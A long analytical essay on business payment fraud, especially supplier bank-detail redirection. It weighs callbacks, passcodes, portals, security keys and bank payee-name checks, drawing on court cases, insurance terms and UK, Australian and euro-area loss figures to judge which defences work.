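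Small firms may not have a second person to spare. ACFE found that 41% of victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees had management review, compared with 79% of larger ones. GAO advises agencies that can't separate duties to design another control, and for supplier fraud that control need not involve a second approver. On the invented figures used earlier, one clerk who confirms every change with the real supplier, and makes a mistake 5% of the time, would let through at most 5 frauds in 100, compared with 18 for two approvers who rely on the same email.

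## Whether a check outside email still proves who is asking

A clerk who calls a supplier to confirm a new bank account can do better than two approvers reading the same email, but only if the person she reaches really is the supplier. Companies try to ensure this with phone calls, passcodes, video meetings, supplier portals and security keys. How much each of these proves depends on who controls the phone, account or key at the other end, how the company first recorded it, and what someone has to do to replace it. For example, an attacker who cannot answer the supplier's phone may still be able to tell the company that the supplier has a new number.

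### Incoming and outgoing calls

Voice cloning changes how a caller sounds but not where the phone network sends a call. If a fraudster rings the manufacturer's clerk in the account manager's voice, the clerk can judge the call only by the voice and the number on her screen, and criminals can fake both. Listeners usually mistake a cloned voice for the real one, so a familiar voice on an incoming call proves little. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) tells people not to trust caller ID when a supposed bank employee rings.

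When the clerk rings the supplier on the number in the supplier record, the network connects her to whoever holds that number. A fraudster with a perfect copy of the account manager's voice still can't answer the call without taking over the line or getting the number in the record changed beforehand.

### How callbacks fail

The simplest mistake is to call a number that the fraudster supplied. The firm in the AFP survey did this when it rang the number in a false email, and nobody there spoke to the real client until a wire to the fraudster had bounced. A log entry reading "called to confirm bank details" would still have been accurate.

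Calling the number in the supplier record avoids this mistake unless somebody has already altered the record, in which case the clerk may be calling the fraudster. According to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*, a fraudster began in December 2024 by submitting a fake supplier contact form in Workday, a system for managing finance and personnel records. City staff later changed the vendor's bank account, and $1.52 million went to the fraudster. The city recovered $721,236.

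The clothing retailer The Children's Place lost $967,714 in July 2017, in two payments three days apart. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *When Is Hacking Covered by Insurance?* (2019) summarises the company's account, in which a hacker entered an email conversation with its Thai supplier and used a forged letter and an altered vendor set-up form. Set-up forms often include phone numbers as well as bank details, so staff who update a supplier's record from a false form could replace both at once.

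Companies need to guard changes to contact details as strictly as changes to bank accounts. A fraudster could announce a new phone number, which few clerks would find alarming, and ask for the bank change a few weeks later. The clerk should confirm a new number by calling the old one.

A criminal could also take over the supplier's line, for example by persuading a mobile operator to move the number to another SIM card. Thieves do this to intercept login codes, but documented supplier frauds seem to involve it rarely, if at all. An office landline has no SIM card, but many offices now take calls through internet phone services. If the service uses the same login as the mailbox, someone who has stolen that login may be able to answer the phone too.

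Even a call to the right line can reach someone who has already fallen for the fraud. In July 2015 Loann Lien, the controller of Principle Solutions, received an email that seemed to come from a managing director, Josh Nazarian. It told her to wire money for a secret acquisition and to deal only with a lawyer named Mark Leach. According to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Principle Solutions Group, LLC v. Ironshore Indemnity, Inc* (2019), the company's bank, Wells Fargo, held the wire and asked for verification. Claims Journal's *Policy Limit Doesn't Bar Claim for Loss From $1.7M Phishing Scam* (2019) reports that a bank investigator called Lien, who then called "Leach", and he assured her that he had spoken to Nazarian. She passed this on to the bank, which released the wire.

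The company sent more than $1.7 million about two hours after the first email. The bank had called the right employee, but the call confirmed only that she wanted the payment made. Nazarian, who could have exposed the fraud, was out of the office that day, and Lien did not speak to him until the next.

A phone check could also fail at the supplier. The clerk rings the account manager, who doesn't handle banking and offers to check with a colleague in finance. If he checks by email, a fraudster with access to his mailbox can answer. The clerk should ask to speak to someone who knows the supplier's bank details, and should ask that person to state the account number. Yes-or-no questions are less reliable, because a busy account manager might say yes to "You emailed us about the invoice, didn't you?" while thinking of a genuine email.

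Some companies start a check outside email but don't finish it. In April 2022 a fraudster broke into the email account of Mobius, an Australian electrical engineering firm, and told its customer Inoteq that Mobius had changed banks. According to *Liability for bank payment fraud*, a commentary on the case by the lawyer Blackmore, an Inoteq employee rang a contact in Mobius's accounts department. The contact remembered saying that the bank details had not changed, but the line was bad and the caller couldn't make out the answer. The Inoteq employee then emailed Mobius for proof, and the fraudster sent a forged letter. Inoteq paid A$235,400, of which its bank recovered A$43,541.

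The call had reached an honest person with the right answer, so a second call would probably have saved the money. Inoteq went back to email instead, which let the fraudster answer the question.

A fraudster hacked the purchasing manager's mailbox at SJ Computers and used it to forward false invoices to the chief executive. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* reports that the chief executive rang the supplier about the new bank account, left a voicemail, and paid when the fraudster's deadline arrived without a reply from the supplier.

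*Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor, LLC v. Illinois Union Insurance Company* (Eleventh Circuit, 2022) describes a phone call made too early to catch a fraud. An employee of Star Title, a Florida company that handles the closing of home sales, needed to pay off a seller's mortgage and rang the lender on a number the seller had given her. The person who answered told her to send her request to an email address. She then received a fraudulent email with payment instructions, followed by a matching fax. She checked the loan number, the names and the amount, and a colleague checked that the figures in the software matched those on paper, but nobody rang the lender to verify the account in the instructions. The email and the fax agreed, presumably because the fraudster had sent both.

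A callback rule has to cover calls that don't produce a clear answer. The change should stay on hold until someone at the supplier answers the question over the phone. The clerk should also be wary if someone claiming to be the supplier rings back from another number. Some phone systems email a notice of each voicemail, so a fraudster with access to the supplier's email might learn that she had left a message and return the call himself in a cloned voice.

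### Cloned voices and callbacks

There seems to be no well-documented case of a voice clone answering a call to a number that the company already had on file. In the best-known cases, the criminals arranged the contact. The victims at Arup and in the case that Resilience describes joined online meetings, and at Ferrari the impostor rang the executive. These cases don't support the occasional claim that voice cloning has defeated the callback.

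The lack of published cases in which a cloned voice defeated a proper callback is weaker evidence than it may sound. Companies rarely publish details of how they lost money, and a victim might not discover that a criminal had taken over the supplier's line. An employee who dialled the number in the email might also tell an investigator that they had called the supplier. But there is good reason to expect such cases to be rare, because the criminal must first control the supplier's line or the record of its number. A criminal who does could often succeed without a cloned voice, particularly if the clerk has never met the account manager.

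Voice cloning would matter most where the clerk knows the voice well. A cloned voice on a diverted line could reassure her when a stranger's might make her suspicious. Cloning also makes shortcuts more dangerous, because a clerk who gets a call from the "account manager" while looking up the number may feel she no longer needs to dial it.

### What insurers and courts expect

Many standard crime policies require an employee who receives a transfer request to confirm it by calling a previously validated number, according to the insurance broker Brown & Brown's *The Ins and Outs of Social Engineering Coverage*. Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026) reports that insurers often cover a loss only if the company used specified verification methods before sending the money.

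Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that represents policyholders, objects in *Call Me Maybe* (2023) that insurers charge premiums for cover against fraudulent instructions and then require the policyholder to verify each change independently. Some policies require the check to use a different means of communication from the request. The complaint has some force, because a company that verifies properly will usually discover the fraud, which leaves the insurer to pay mainly when a proper check fails. But the requirement also gives the company a strong reason to call, and the call is worth more to it than a claim would be.

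Insurance may also cover only part of the loss. An article in the National Law Review puts common limits for this kind of loss at $25,000 to $250,000. SJ Computers' policy had a limit of $100,000 for social engineering fraud and $1 million for computer fraud, and the court refused to treat its loss as computer fraud. With a $100,000 limit, the manufacturer in the $180,000 example would lose at least $80,000 even if its insurer accepted the claim.

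Courts have said little about what counts as adequate verification. Star Title's insurance policy covered a deceptive transfer only if the company had "verified in accordance with Your internal procedures" that the request was authentic. The trial court found that Star Title had not tried to do this. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the insurer's refusal to pay because the mortgage lender was not Star Title's employee, customer, client or vendor, and it expressly did not decide the verification question.

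That point matters to any company whose policy has similar wording. Star Title had a procedure, in which two people compared documents, but it did not require anyone to phone the lender. If the condition means only that staff must follow the company's own procedure, a company with a poor procedure could satisfy it, while one with a strict procedure that somebody skipped could lose its cover. A condition that requires a call to a previously recorded number avoids this result.

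Principle Solutions did better in court. Its insurer argued that the bank's intervention had broken the link between the false email and the loss. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed, since the fraudsters had planned for such a check by telling Lien to deal only with "Leach". The dissenting judge thought a jury should decide. The disputed policy wording had no callback condition, so the ruling doesn't help a company that ignored one in its own policy.

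Courts have also had to decide whether the payer or the supplier bears an uninsured loss, and several have blamed a payer who failed to check. In the Mobius case, the Western Australian court said of the payer, Inoteq, that "it would have taken little effort to make another telephone call". It did not hold the supplier, Mobius, responsible for the security of its mailbox, partly because Inoteq had no evidence of what better protection would have cost or whether it would have worked. The court ordered Inoteq to pay the outstanding A$191,859 plus interest, according to the law firm Holding Redlich. Blackmore cautions that the ruling comes from a fairly low court and does not bind higher ones.

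A South African court reached a similar result in 2024 after a customer accepted new bank details for a supplier it had dealt with for seven years. ITLawCo's *Gripper Company (Pty) Ltd v Ganedhi Trading Enterprises CC* reports the judge's view that even a quick phone call would have revealed the fraud. In California, an impostor used emails and a phone call to divert a $475,000 legal settlement, and an appeal court left the loss with the payer's side in May 2025, according to Business Law Today (2025). Another article in the National Law Review explains that the trial court counted the impostor's dead phone number among the missed warning signs. An impostor could avoid that sign by renting a working number.

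These rulings give companies a legal reason to call back, but neither they nor the insurers' advice is evidence of how often callbacks work. Resilience lists callbacks, staff training and dual sign-off among the things that stop these losses, but its published findings don't compare clients who called with clients who did not. Insurers may also undercount skipped calls, because a company that skipped a required call has less reason to file a claim.

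Some transfer frauds never reach a clerk who could make a callback. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* says criminals sent false instructions straight to the bank in 20% of the 2025 transfer frauds it covers. In those cases, the useful call is from the bank to its customer. That call should work better than it did for Principle Solutions, because nobody at the company has been persuaded that the payment is genuine.

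### Passcodes

A passcode that two firms agree in advance can protect an incoming call, which a callback cannot do. If the account manager rings the clerk and gives the right code, she has evidence that a clone of his voice could not supply. But the code no longer proves anything once it appears in a mailbox the attacker can read, and even a code agreed by phone may end up there if a colleague loses it and someone emails it to them.

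Firms sometimes verify identity with information that seems secret but appears throughout their correspondence. In February 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workday Security Update* (2026) announced that employees would have to enter the full number of the account on file before they could view or change their bank details. Six wrong attempts lock them out until somebody restores access by hand. This check is sensible for payroll, since colleagues and customers seldom see an employee's account number, although an old email to the personnel department might contain it. It would be nearly useless for verifying suppliers, because they print their account numbers on their invoices.

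People forget passcodes that they use only once a year. When a caller can't give the code, the clerk's only good option is to ring the number on file, which is the check she would have made without a code. A caller can also steal a code by pretending to be the other firm and asking for it. To prevent this, the two firms would need a rule about who says the code first, or a fresh code for each payment. Fewer than half of the organisations in the AFP survey use passcodes, perhaps partly because of this inconvenience.

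### Recorded video confirmation

One company in the AFP article had new suppliers confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. But anyone with the link can join such a call, and companies usually send links by email, so a fraudster with access to the mailbox can join instead. The recording then shows a forged face, or the real face of somebody the clerk has never met. It could help an investigator, and having to appear on camera may deter less determined criminals, but it doesn't prove that the person speaks for the supplier.

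A video meeting would be a much stronger check if the clerk arranged it by calling the supplier's main office on a number from an independent source and asking for the finance department, though most of the proof would then come from the phone call. Video might still help if the person who negotiated the contract face to face joins the meeting and asks about things neither side has written down.

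New suppliers are harder to check than existing ones because the company has no earlier record to compare them with. A clerk can look up the supplier's number on an official register or ask a colleague who has visited the premises. Either check is slower than a video call, but the company needs to do it only once for each supplier, and every later callback depends on it.

### Supplier portals

With a supplier portal, each supplier logs in and maintains its own bank details, so the clerk doesn't have to act on an email. But the portal may offer little protection if it sends password resets to the supplier's email address, because a fraudster who can read that email can request a reset and log in. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, blocks that route but leaves others.

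The best evidence of how such logins fail comes from payroll systems, where employees enter their own bank details much as suppliers do in a portal. In October 2025 Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-2657, which diverted salaries at American universities. The group's emails about campus illness or staff misconduct linked to false login pages, which sat between the employee and the real site and captured both the password and the login code. Some accounts required only a password. Once inside, the group changed the employee's bank details in Workday and set up inbox rules to delete Workday's warning emails. In some cases it also added its own phone numbers as login devices so that it could approve later logins.

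Microsoft counted 11 hijacked accounts at three universities, which the group used to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. KnowBe4's *Alert* (2026) reports that another group diverted Canadian salaries by placing false sign-in pages at the top of search results for "Office 365". The FBI's 2025 warning covers a wider range of hijacked accounts, including bank, payroll and health savings accounts. The FBI received more than 5,100 complaints between January and late November 2025, with losses above $262 million.

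Other criminals ask the help desk to let them in instead of using a false login page. *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks* (Prince, 2025), an article for the login company Okta, describes callers who pose as employees and ask for a password reset. If the help desk agrees, they try to enrol their own device for the second login step, then look for payroll software where they can change the employee's bank details. Okta has seen this in education, manufacturing and retail.

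*Anatomy of an Attack*, by Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who talked several help desks into resetting passwords and enrolling new devices. The attacker got past the staff's verification questions. Unit 42 explains that such attackers often phone several times just to learn which questions the help desk asks, then look up the answers. The changes affected three employees and went back weeks, and the company found out only when people complained that their pay was missing. A supplier might take longer to notice a missing payment, because customers often pay late, while employees expect their pay on a fixed day.

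In these payroll cases, the criminals were mostly after individual salaries. There is much less public evidence of help desks giving away supplier logins. But the weakness lies in the reset process, which supplier portals also need, and a $180,000 invoice is worth far more effort to a criminal than one month's pay. Suppliers may also be harder to verify, because a supplier's bookkeeper is a stranger at another company, whereas the help desk can look up an employee's manager or ask the employee to come to the office.

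### Security keys and signed approvals

Microsoft recommends replacing codes with logins that a fake page cannot capture, such as security keys or passkeys, and Okta gives similar advice. The FBI warns that multi-factor authentication won't protect someone who lands on a fraudulent login page, which is true of codes but not of properly configured keys. A key would have stopped Storm-2657's fake pages, provided the site did not let the user fall back on a code.

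A signed approval ties a request to a secret key that the supplier keeps on a device. The manufacturer stores the matching public key. When the supplier wants to change its bank account, its software uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the exact text of the request, including the new account number. The manufacturer's software then uses the public key to check the signature against the request. The check fails if anyone has altered a digit of the account number, and nobody can make a valid signature without the secret key. A fraudster could write a perfect email from the supplier's own mailbox and still fail this check, as long as the stolen login doesn't give access to the secret key.

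This removes the need to judge a message or a voice each time a supplier changes banks. But the manufacturer has to be sure it recorded the right public key. If the key arrived by email, a fraudster with access to the mailbox could have sent his own instead. Suppliers will also lose devices, replace staff and forget to hand over keys, and somebody has to judge each request for a replacement key.

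The number of such decisions might not fall. If 5% of a company's 2,000 suppliers change banks each year, it has 100 changes to confirm. It would have just as many resets to confirm if 5% a year lost a key or the employee who held it. These figures are invented, but staff turnover alone could easily cause that many resets. An attacker can also claim to have lost a key at any time, so the attempts that now go to the payments team would go to whoever handles resets.

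Moving the decision is still useful. A company can assign resets to a few trained people who have no invoice to pay and no reason to hurry, and it can require more proof than would be practical for every payment. It can also limit what one deceived employee can give away. Brett Winterford, who heads threat intelligence at Okta, advises companies not to let first-line help desk staff change login devices, and to let them issue only temporary access codes after verifying the caller. Khilnani's article for Wells Fargo, *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape*, recommends that two employees, on different computers, handle any change to who can use a bank portal or critical internal system.

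For most suppliers, the best evidence available to whoever approves the reset is a call to the phone number that the manufacturer recorded before the request. A company that buys security keys for its suppliers will therefore still depend on a good callback, at least for resets. A supplier that has lost its key, moved offices and changed its phone number may have to prove its identity in person.

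### The $180,000 request

The table sets out how the fraudster in the supplier's mailbox would fare against each check.

| Check the manufacturer uses | What the fraudster can do | What would still stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Callback to a number recorded before the thread | Ask the manufacturer to record a new number | The real supplier answers the old one |
| Callback to the number in his email | Answer it | Nothing |
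| Passcode that the firms agreed by phone | Say he has forgotten it | The clerk refuses to go on without it |
| Passcode that the firms agreed by email | Read it | Nothing |
| Old account number as proof of identity | Copy it from an invoice | Nothing |
| Video meeting, with the link sent by email | Join with a forged face | The clerk notices the forgery |
| Portal that resets passwords by email alone | Reset the password | Nothing |
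| Portal or signed request that needs the supplier's key | Report the key lost | Reset staff ring the old number |

In the simplest version, the clerk rings the number that has been in the supplier record for three years and asks which account the manufacturer should pay. The account manager or his finance department gives the old account number, and the fraud fails. The call takes a few minutes. It works even if the email is flawless and the fraudster has cloned the account manager's voice, because the call goes to the real supplier.

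The clerk needs to check when the supplier's phone number last changed, since a change made a month ago may be part of the same fraud. If it changed recently, she should use an older number from a signed contract or an earlier paper invoice. If the account manager is on holiday, she can ask the supplier's switchboard for the finance department. She should not use a mobile number from the automatic reply to her email, because the fraudster could have written that reply.

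If the fraudster is in the manufacturer's own systems instead, he may be able to edit a shared list of callback numbers. A printed list, or a locked copy of the supplier record that staff cannot edit with an ordinary email login, would stop him from changing the old number. A list that only two people can change would also make it harder for him to replace the number by deceiving one clerk.

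## Whether the bank's check of the payee's name catches what the company missed

If the manufacturer's clerk never calls the supplier, the bank receiving the $180,000 still knows who holds the account. A payee-name check gives the payer some of that information before the money leaves. If the company has believed the email, the check may be its last chance to discover the fraud.

### What the bank compares

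When the clerk enters a name and an account number, her bank asks the payee's bank whether the two belong together, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). The payee's bank replies with a match, a close match, no match, or a notice that it could not check. If it is a close match, the clerk also sees the name on the account and can judge whether she misspelled it.

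The details vary by country. In the Australian scheme, a payer who gets no match on a personal account sees a warning but not the holder's name, to protect the holder's privacy (Australian Payments Plus, *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers*, 2026). For business accounts, the bank may show the name whatever the result. The check runs only the first time a customer pays a given account.

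The check does not block a payment, whatever its result. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator advises payers to treat "no match" as possible fraud and to contact the payee before continuing, but the payer decides whether to go ahead.

Reading the mailbox doesn't help a fraudster pass this check. He may know the supplier's exact legal name, but he also needs an account in that name, because the receiving bank compares the clerk's entry with its own customer file. To get a match, he would have to deceive both the clerk and a bank, which asks new customers for identity documents.

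### How a redirected payment can still get through

The check compares the account holder's name with whatever name the clerk types. If the email asks her to pay a differently named company, such as a supposed parent of the supplier, and she types that name, the bank may correctly report a match. The name therefore has to come from the contract or the old supplier record, never from the request.

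A fraudster could also use an account in a name close to the supplier's. If the name has one extra word, a clerk may assume that the shorter version is an abbreviation. Or the fraudster could prepare the clerk for the bank's warning by writing that a finance company now collects the supplier's invoices. Some honest suppliers do this, so the story is believable, and only a callback would test it.

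Honest payments also fail the check often enough to make warnings look routine. ABBL's *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg's financial sector* reports that, in early results from the country's banks, 60% of transfers produced a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while the banks could not check the other 7%. According to Chronicle.lu's *Verification of Payee System Successfully Implemented by Luxembourg Banks*, the bankers say trade names, abbreviations and acronyms may cause the discrepancies. Mismatches should become less common as payers correct their payee lists.

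By a rough calculation, few such warnings involve fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports about 90 scam payments per million sent through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system. At Luxembourg's rate, a million payments would produce 140,000 "no match" warnings. Even if all 90 scams set one off, only about one warning in 1,500 would concern fraud. A payer could therefore ignore a few dozen warnings and be right every time.

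A "no match" result is much more likely to indicate fraud when a long-standing supplier has just asked to be paid into a new account, because few payments follow such a request but a large share of redirected invoices do. A mismatch in that situation should always prompt a phone call to the supplier. The clerk who received the request may already have an explanation for the mismatch, so the person who approves the change should see the bank's result too.

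### Payments the check may miss

Companies often pay suppliers in batches, uploading a file of payments from their accounting software to the bank without typing any names. The EU regulation that introduced the check lets business customers opt out of it when they submit payments as a package. Opting out is convenient, but it removes the check from the payments that invoice fraudsters most want to redirect.

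A company that doesn't opt out of the check may get a long list of exceptions. At Luxembourg's early rates, a file of 60 payments would produce about eight "no match" results, 11 close matches and four payments that the bank could not check. A clerk with a payment deadline will be tempted to release them all. As with callbacks, it is better to check the name when someone asks to change the supplier record.

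According to Frontier Economics, the check covers about 99% of Faster Payments in the UK and nearly all retail payments through CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. Neither figure includes Bacs, the slower system that many companies use for wages and supplier invoices. Criminals also use Bacs, and losses to scams paid through it were £23.5 million in 2020, £27.9 million in 2023 and £19.1 million in 2025.

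Foreign accounts are a larger gap. British payers lost £69.6 million through international payments to scammers in 2025, three times as much as in 2020. That total covers every kind of scam, including investment fraud, so it doesn't show that invoice fraudsters moved abroad to avoid the check, though they could. The companies in the SEC's 2018 investigation that paid false invoices thought they were paying foreign suppliers, so a new foreign account wouldn't seem unusual.

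### What happened to invoice fraud in the UK

The UK has comparable loss figures for every year since 2020, when its largest banks introduced their name check, called Confirmation of Payee. The figures below come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects losses from British banks. The last two columns total its categories in two groups. In redirection frauds, the victim means to pay someone genuine, or obeys someone posing as a boss, the bank or the police. In the others, the victim means to pay the fraudster, who is posing as a seller, an investment firm or a romantic partner.

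| Year | Invoice fraud, business accounts | Business cases | All redirection frauds | Frauds by false sellers, investments and partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £43.6m | 1,818 | £220m | £201m |
| 2021 | £36.8m | 1,775 | £284m | £299m |
| 2022 | £34.5m | 1,469 | £241m | £245m |
| 2023 | £35.0m | 1,625 | £198m | £262m |
| 2024 | £32.3m | 1,307 | £160m | £324m |
| 2025 | £28.0m | 1,217 | £139m | £437m |

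Invoice fraud against businesses fell by 36% in five years, while the frauds in the last column more than doubled. We would expect roughly this if the check works. Somebody paying a false invoice is more likely to see a warning than somebody buying a car that doesn't exist, because the car buyer knows the seller by the name on the account and the check finds a match. The average business loss per case hardly changed, from about £24,000 in 2020 to £23,000 in 2025, so the fall came from fewer successful frauds.

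The timing fits less well, because redirection frauds rose by 29% in 2021, the check's first full year. They rose mostly because criminals posing as banks and the police took more. A caller who keeps a frightened victim on the line can explain a warning away. Many smaller banks also didn't offer the check until regulators extended it in 2023 and 2024, which left criminals plenty of accounts to use.

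Other things changed besides the name check. Many banks joined a voluntary refund code in 2019, and it covered about 90% of relevant payments by 2022. The widest extension of the check coincided with the compulsory refund rules of October 2024, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Anti-fraud tool Confirmation of Payee expanded to hundreds of more firms*. The same month, a new law gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments. UK Finance credits the fall in invoice fraud to banks' spending on prevention and to customer education, without singling out the name check.

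Older figures make the check look more effective than the evidence supports. According to Finextra's *Businesses lose £93m to invoice scams in 2018*, British businesses lost £92.7 million to these frauds that year, more than three times the 2025 figure. UK Finance warns that it has no comparable data from before 2020. Even if the figures were comparable, three quarters of the fall would have happened by 2020, when banks had barely started checking names.

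*Shaping payments in Australia*, an article from Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, credits the check with a 20–40% reduction in losses from some types of fraud. It also reports a 59% fall in claims for payments sent to the wrong account by mistake. The second figure is better evidence that the check has an effect, because when someone mistypes an account number, no fraudster is there to explain away the mismatch.

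I would guess that the check accounts for a good part of the fall in British invoice fraud, but these figures don't show how much. Losses fell during the years when AI writing tools spread, so the combined effect of the defences outweighed whatever those tools added to invoice fraud.

### Australia and the euro area

Australian banks introduced their check in July 2025, and losses to redirected payments rose from A$152.6 million in 2024 to A$166.8 million in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). Investment scam losses fell by 11%, so the Australian pattern is the reverse of the British one. This is a weak test, because the check ran for only half the year and the total combines reports from several organisations, but it does not support the idea that name checks cut losses quickly.

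One Australian bank told Australian Payments Plus that customers had abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match" result. Just over 10,000 of these, about 2%, were going to accounts on the banks' shared list of suspect accounts. Some of the others were presumably going to mule accounts not yet reported, but most of the mismatches probably came from typing errors or trade names. The bank's figures don't include customers who saw the warning and paid anyway, and that number matters most because the control relies on the payer to stop.

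In one of the scheme's own examples, a customer in Newcastle was about to pay A$6,000 to a business that looked legitimate when the check found a mismatch. Branch staff suggested looking up the business's registration and insurance. The customer came back the next day and confirmed it was a scam.

The euro area calls its check Verification of Payee. *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, published by Latvia's central bank, reports that the bank's own service processed 57.4 million checks between October 2025 and the end of February 2026. In a survey, 68% of Latvians had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. These figures cover usage and opinions, not fraud losses, and an incorrect transfer may be a typing error rather than fraud.

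Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* describes the match status as information the payer can use to decide whether to approve a transfer. A company therefore needs a rule for handling mismatches, because otherwise the person releasing the file decides alone.

### The American rule

American banks don't have to check that the payee's name matches the account. Section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted as law, lets a receiving bank credit a payment by account number alone unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people.

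*Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, decided by the Fourth Circuit in 2025, arose from a supplier impersonation fraud. Studco, a metal fabricator in New York state, had bought steel from Olympic Steel in Ohio for over nine years. In October 2018, criminals who had hacked Studco's email system posed as Olympic and asked Studco to pay a new account at 1st Advantage in Newport News, Virginia. Studco sent four payments totalling $558,868.71. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, who had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money for estate agents.

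The credit union's software had compared the names and stored a warning with each deposit that the payee's name did not include "Taylor", but nobody read the reports. The system produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, some of them because of a missing initial.

The trial court ordered the credit union to repay Studco, reasoning that a careful institution would have noticed the discrepancy. In March 2025 the appeal court reversed the decision, holding that the law required actual knowledge and that it wasn't enough that the credit union would have discovered the problem with due care. The judges argued that reviewing every harmless discrepancy by hand would severely slow a network that carries over 33 billion transfers a year. They also considered it fair to leave the loss with Studco, which had dealt with the impostor and supplied the account number. Studco had not called to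 confirm the change, although the emails came from the wrong domain and gave phone numbers in two different states. In October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025).

The court's argument about cost applies to a receiving bank that must read thousands of warnings. A payee-name check sends each warning to the payer instead, who has far fewer to read and knows what the payment is for. Such a check would have told Studco's staff, before they paid, that the account didn't belong to Olympic. They might still have emailed the fraudster, thinking it was Olympic, to ask why.

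One of the three judges, James Wynn, thought the credit union might have known after all. On 25 October, Taylor's attempts to send two overseas wires set off a sanctions alert, and the compliance manager opened an investigation that included her account history. Anyone who had looked at the stored reports would have seen the mismatches. Studco's last two payments, worth more than $150,000, arrived in November. Wynn still agreed with the result because, in his reading, a payer can claim only against its own bank.

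Under the ruling, a receiving bank may be liable if an employee reads a warning and lets the deposit through, but not if the warning goes unread. This gives banks a reason not to read their warnings, a point the law firm Katten makes in the title of its commentary, *The More You Know Can Hurt You* (2025).

### Nacha's monitoring rules

Nacha's 2026 rules for ACH payments push the other way. They took effect on 20 March for every bank that sends ACH payments, for companies and payment processors that sent at least 6 million payments in 2023, and for banks that received at least 10 million that year. They took effect for the remaining participants on 19 June.

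Each participant must have procedures "reasonably intended" to identify payments that are unauthorised or made under false pretences, and must review those procedures at least once a year. Nobody has to screen every payment, according to the text reproduced by PaymentsFirst. American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026* lists options for a sending bank that finds a suspicious payment, such as stopping it, consulting the customer, or asking the receiving bank to return or freeze the money.

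A receiving bank that followed these rules might have caught Studco's later payments. A reasonable procedure should flag a deposit like the first one, from a steel buyer into an individual's account. The rules allow the bank to review deposits after processing them, which would be too late for the first, but Studco sent its four payments over more than a month. The single $180,000 payment would be much harder to save this way.

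If a bank investigates the first deposit, what it learns could make it liable for the second. This gives it a reason to act quickly after investigating, but also a reason to design procedures that check as little as the rules allow. Nacha's wording gives banks a lot of discretion in designing those procedures.

### Who bears the loss

The table compares the rules for a payer that a false invoice has deceived.

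| Place | Do banks check the name? | Who can claim a refund? | Where a $180,000 loss would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes, for nearly all Faster Payments | Individuals, microenterprises and small charities, up to £85,000 | The manufacturer, less any money the banks recover or choose to repay |
| Euro area | Yes, but businesses can opt out for batches | A payer whose bank failed to make a required check | The manufacturer, if it saw a warning or had opted out |
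| Australia | Yes, under an industry scheme | No sector had duties under the new scams law as of March 2026 | Usually the manufacturer |
| US | No general duty | A payer, through its own bank, if the receiving bank knew of the mismatch | Usually the manufacturer |

The British rules cover no company larger than a microenterprise, which has fewer than ten staff and either turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €2 million. They also exclude Bacs and international payments. The Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on* reports that banks returned 88% of the money covered in the first year, or £112 million.

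In 2025, British banks returned 38% of what business customers lost to invoice fraud, compared with 71% for personal customers, according to UK Finance. For chief-executive fraud, they returned 20% of losses across all victims.

Requiring banks to refund scam victims seems to change what banks do. Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned to evaluate the policy, compared April to December 2023 with the year after the rules began. It dated each scam by its payment date, because UK Finance counts cases when banks close them and some victims of investment scams take 18 months or more to report. On that basis, scam losses through Faster Payments fell by 21%, or about £73 million a year.

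The change among receiving banks matters more for invoice fraud. Under the voluntary code, a bank that held a mule account paid nothing towards refunds, and since October 2024 it has paid half. The five firms with the highest rates of scam money received relative to their size cut those rates by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, some did not reduce theirs. Part of that gap is probably chance, since firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year, but a 94% fall is hard to explain by chance alone.

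A company with no right to a refund may still benefit when banks close scammers' accounts to avoid refunding other victims. The same account could be used to take a pensioner's savings and then the manufacturer's $180,000, so a bank that closes it to avoid refunding the pensioner also protects the manufacturer. Consistent with this, British business losses to all such scams fell by 11% in 2025, although the number of business cases rose by 13%.

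## Whether delay helps when the attacker can wait

If nobody at the manufacturer or its bank spots the $180,000 fraud, the company can still try to slow it down. The AFP notes that time can work "both for and against a fraudster", and the effect depends on how the company uses it. A clerk can treat a hurried request as suspicious, the accounting system can delay payments to a new bank account, and the bank can try to recall a payment that has already gone.

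### Hurry as a warning sign

Many frauds still rush the victim. Principle Solutions wired $1.7 million about two hours after the first false email. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, relays an FBI warning that criminals use lifelike AI fakes to make victims panic and act faster. A clerk who stops whenever someone demands a same-day wire will still catch plenty of fraud.

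Fraudsters hurried partly because waiting worked against them. Someone posing as a chief executive on holiday needs the money before the real one comes back, and a human who spends six weeks writing friendly emails to one clerk has less time for other victims. The demand on the fraudster's time almost disappears when software writes the emails. A fully informed attacker can also see when the manufacturer normally pays, so he has no reason to ask for anything unusual.

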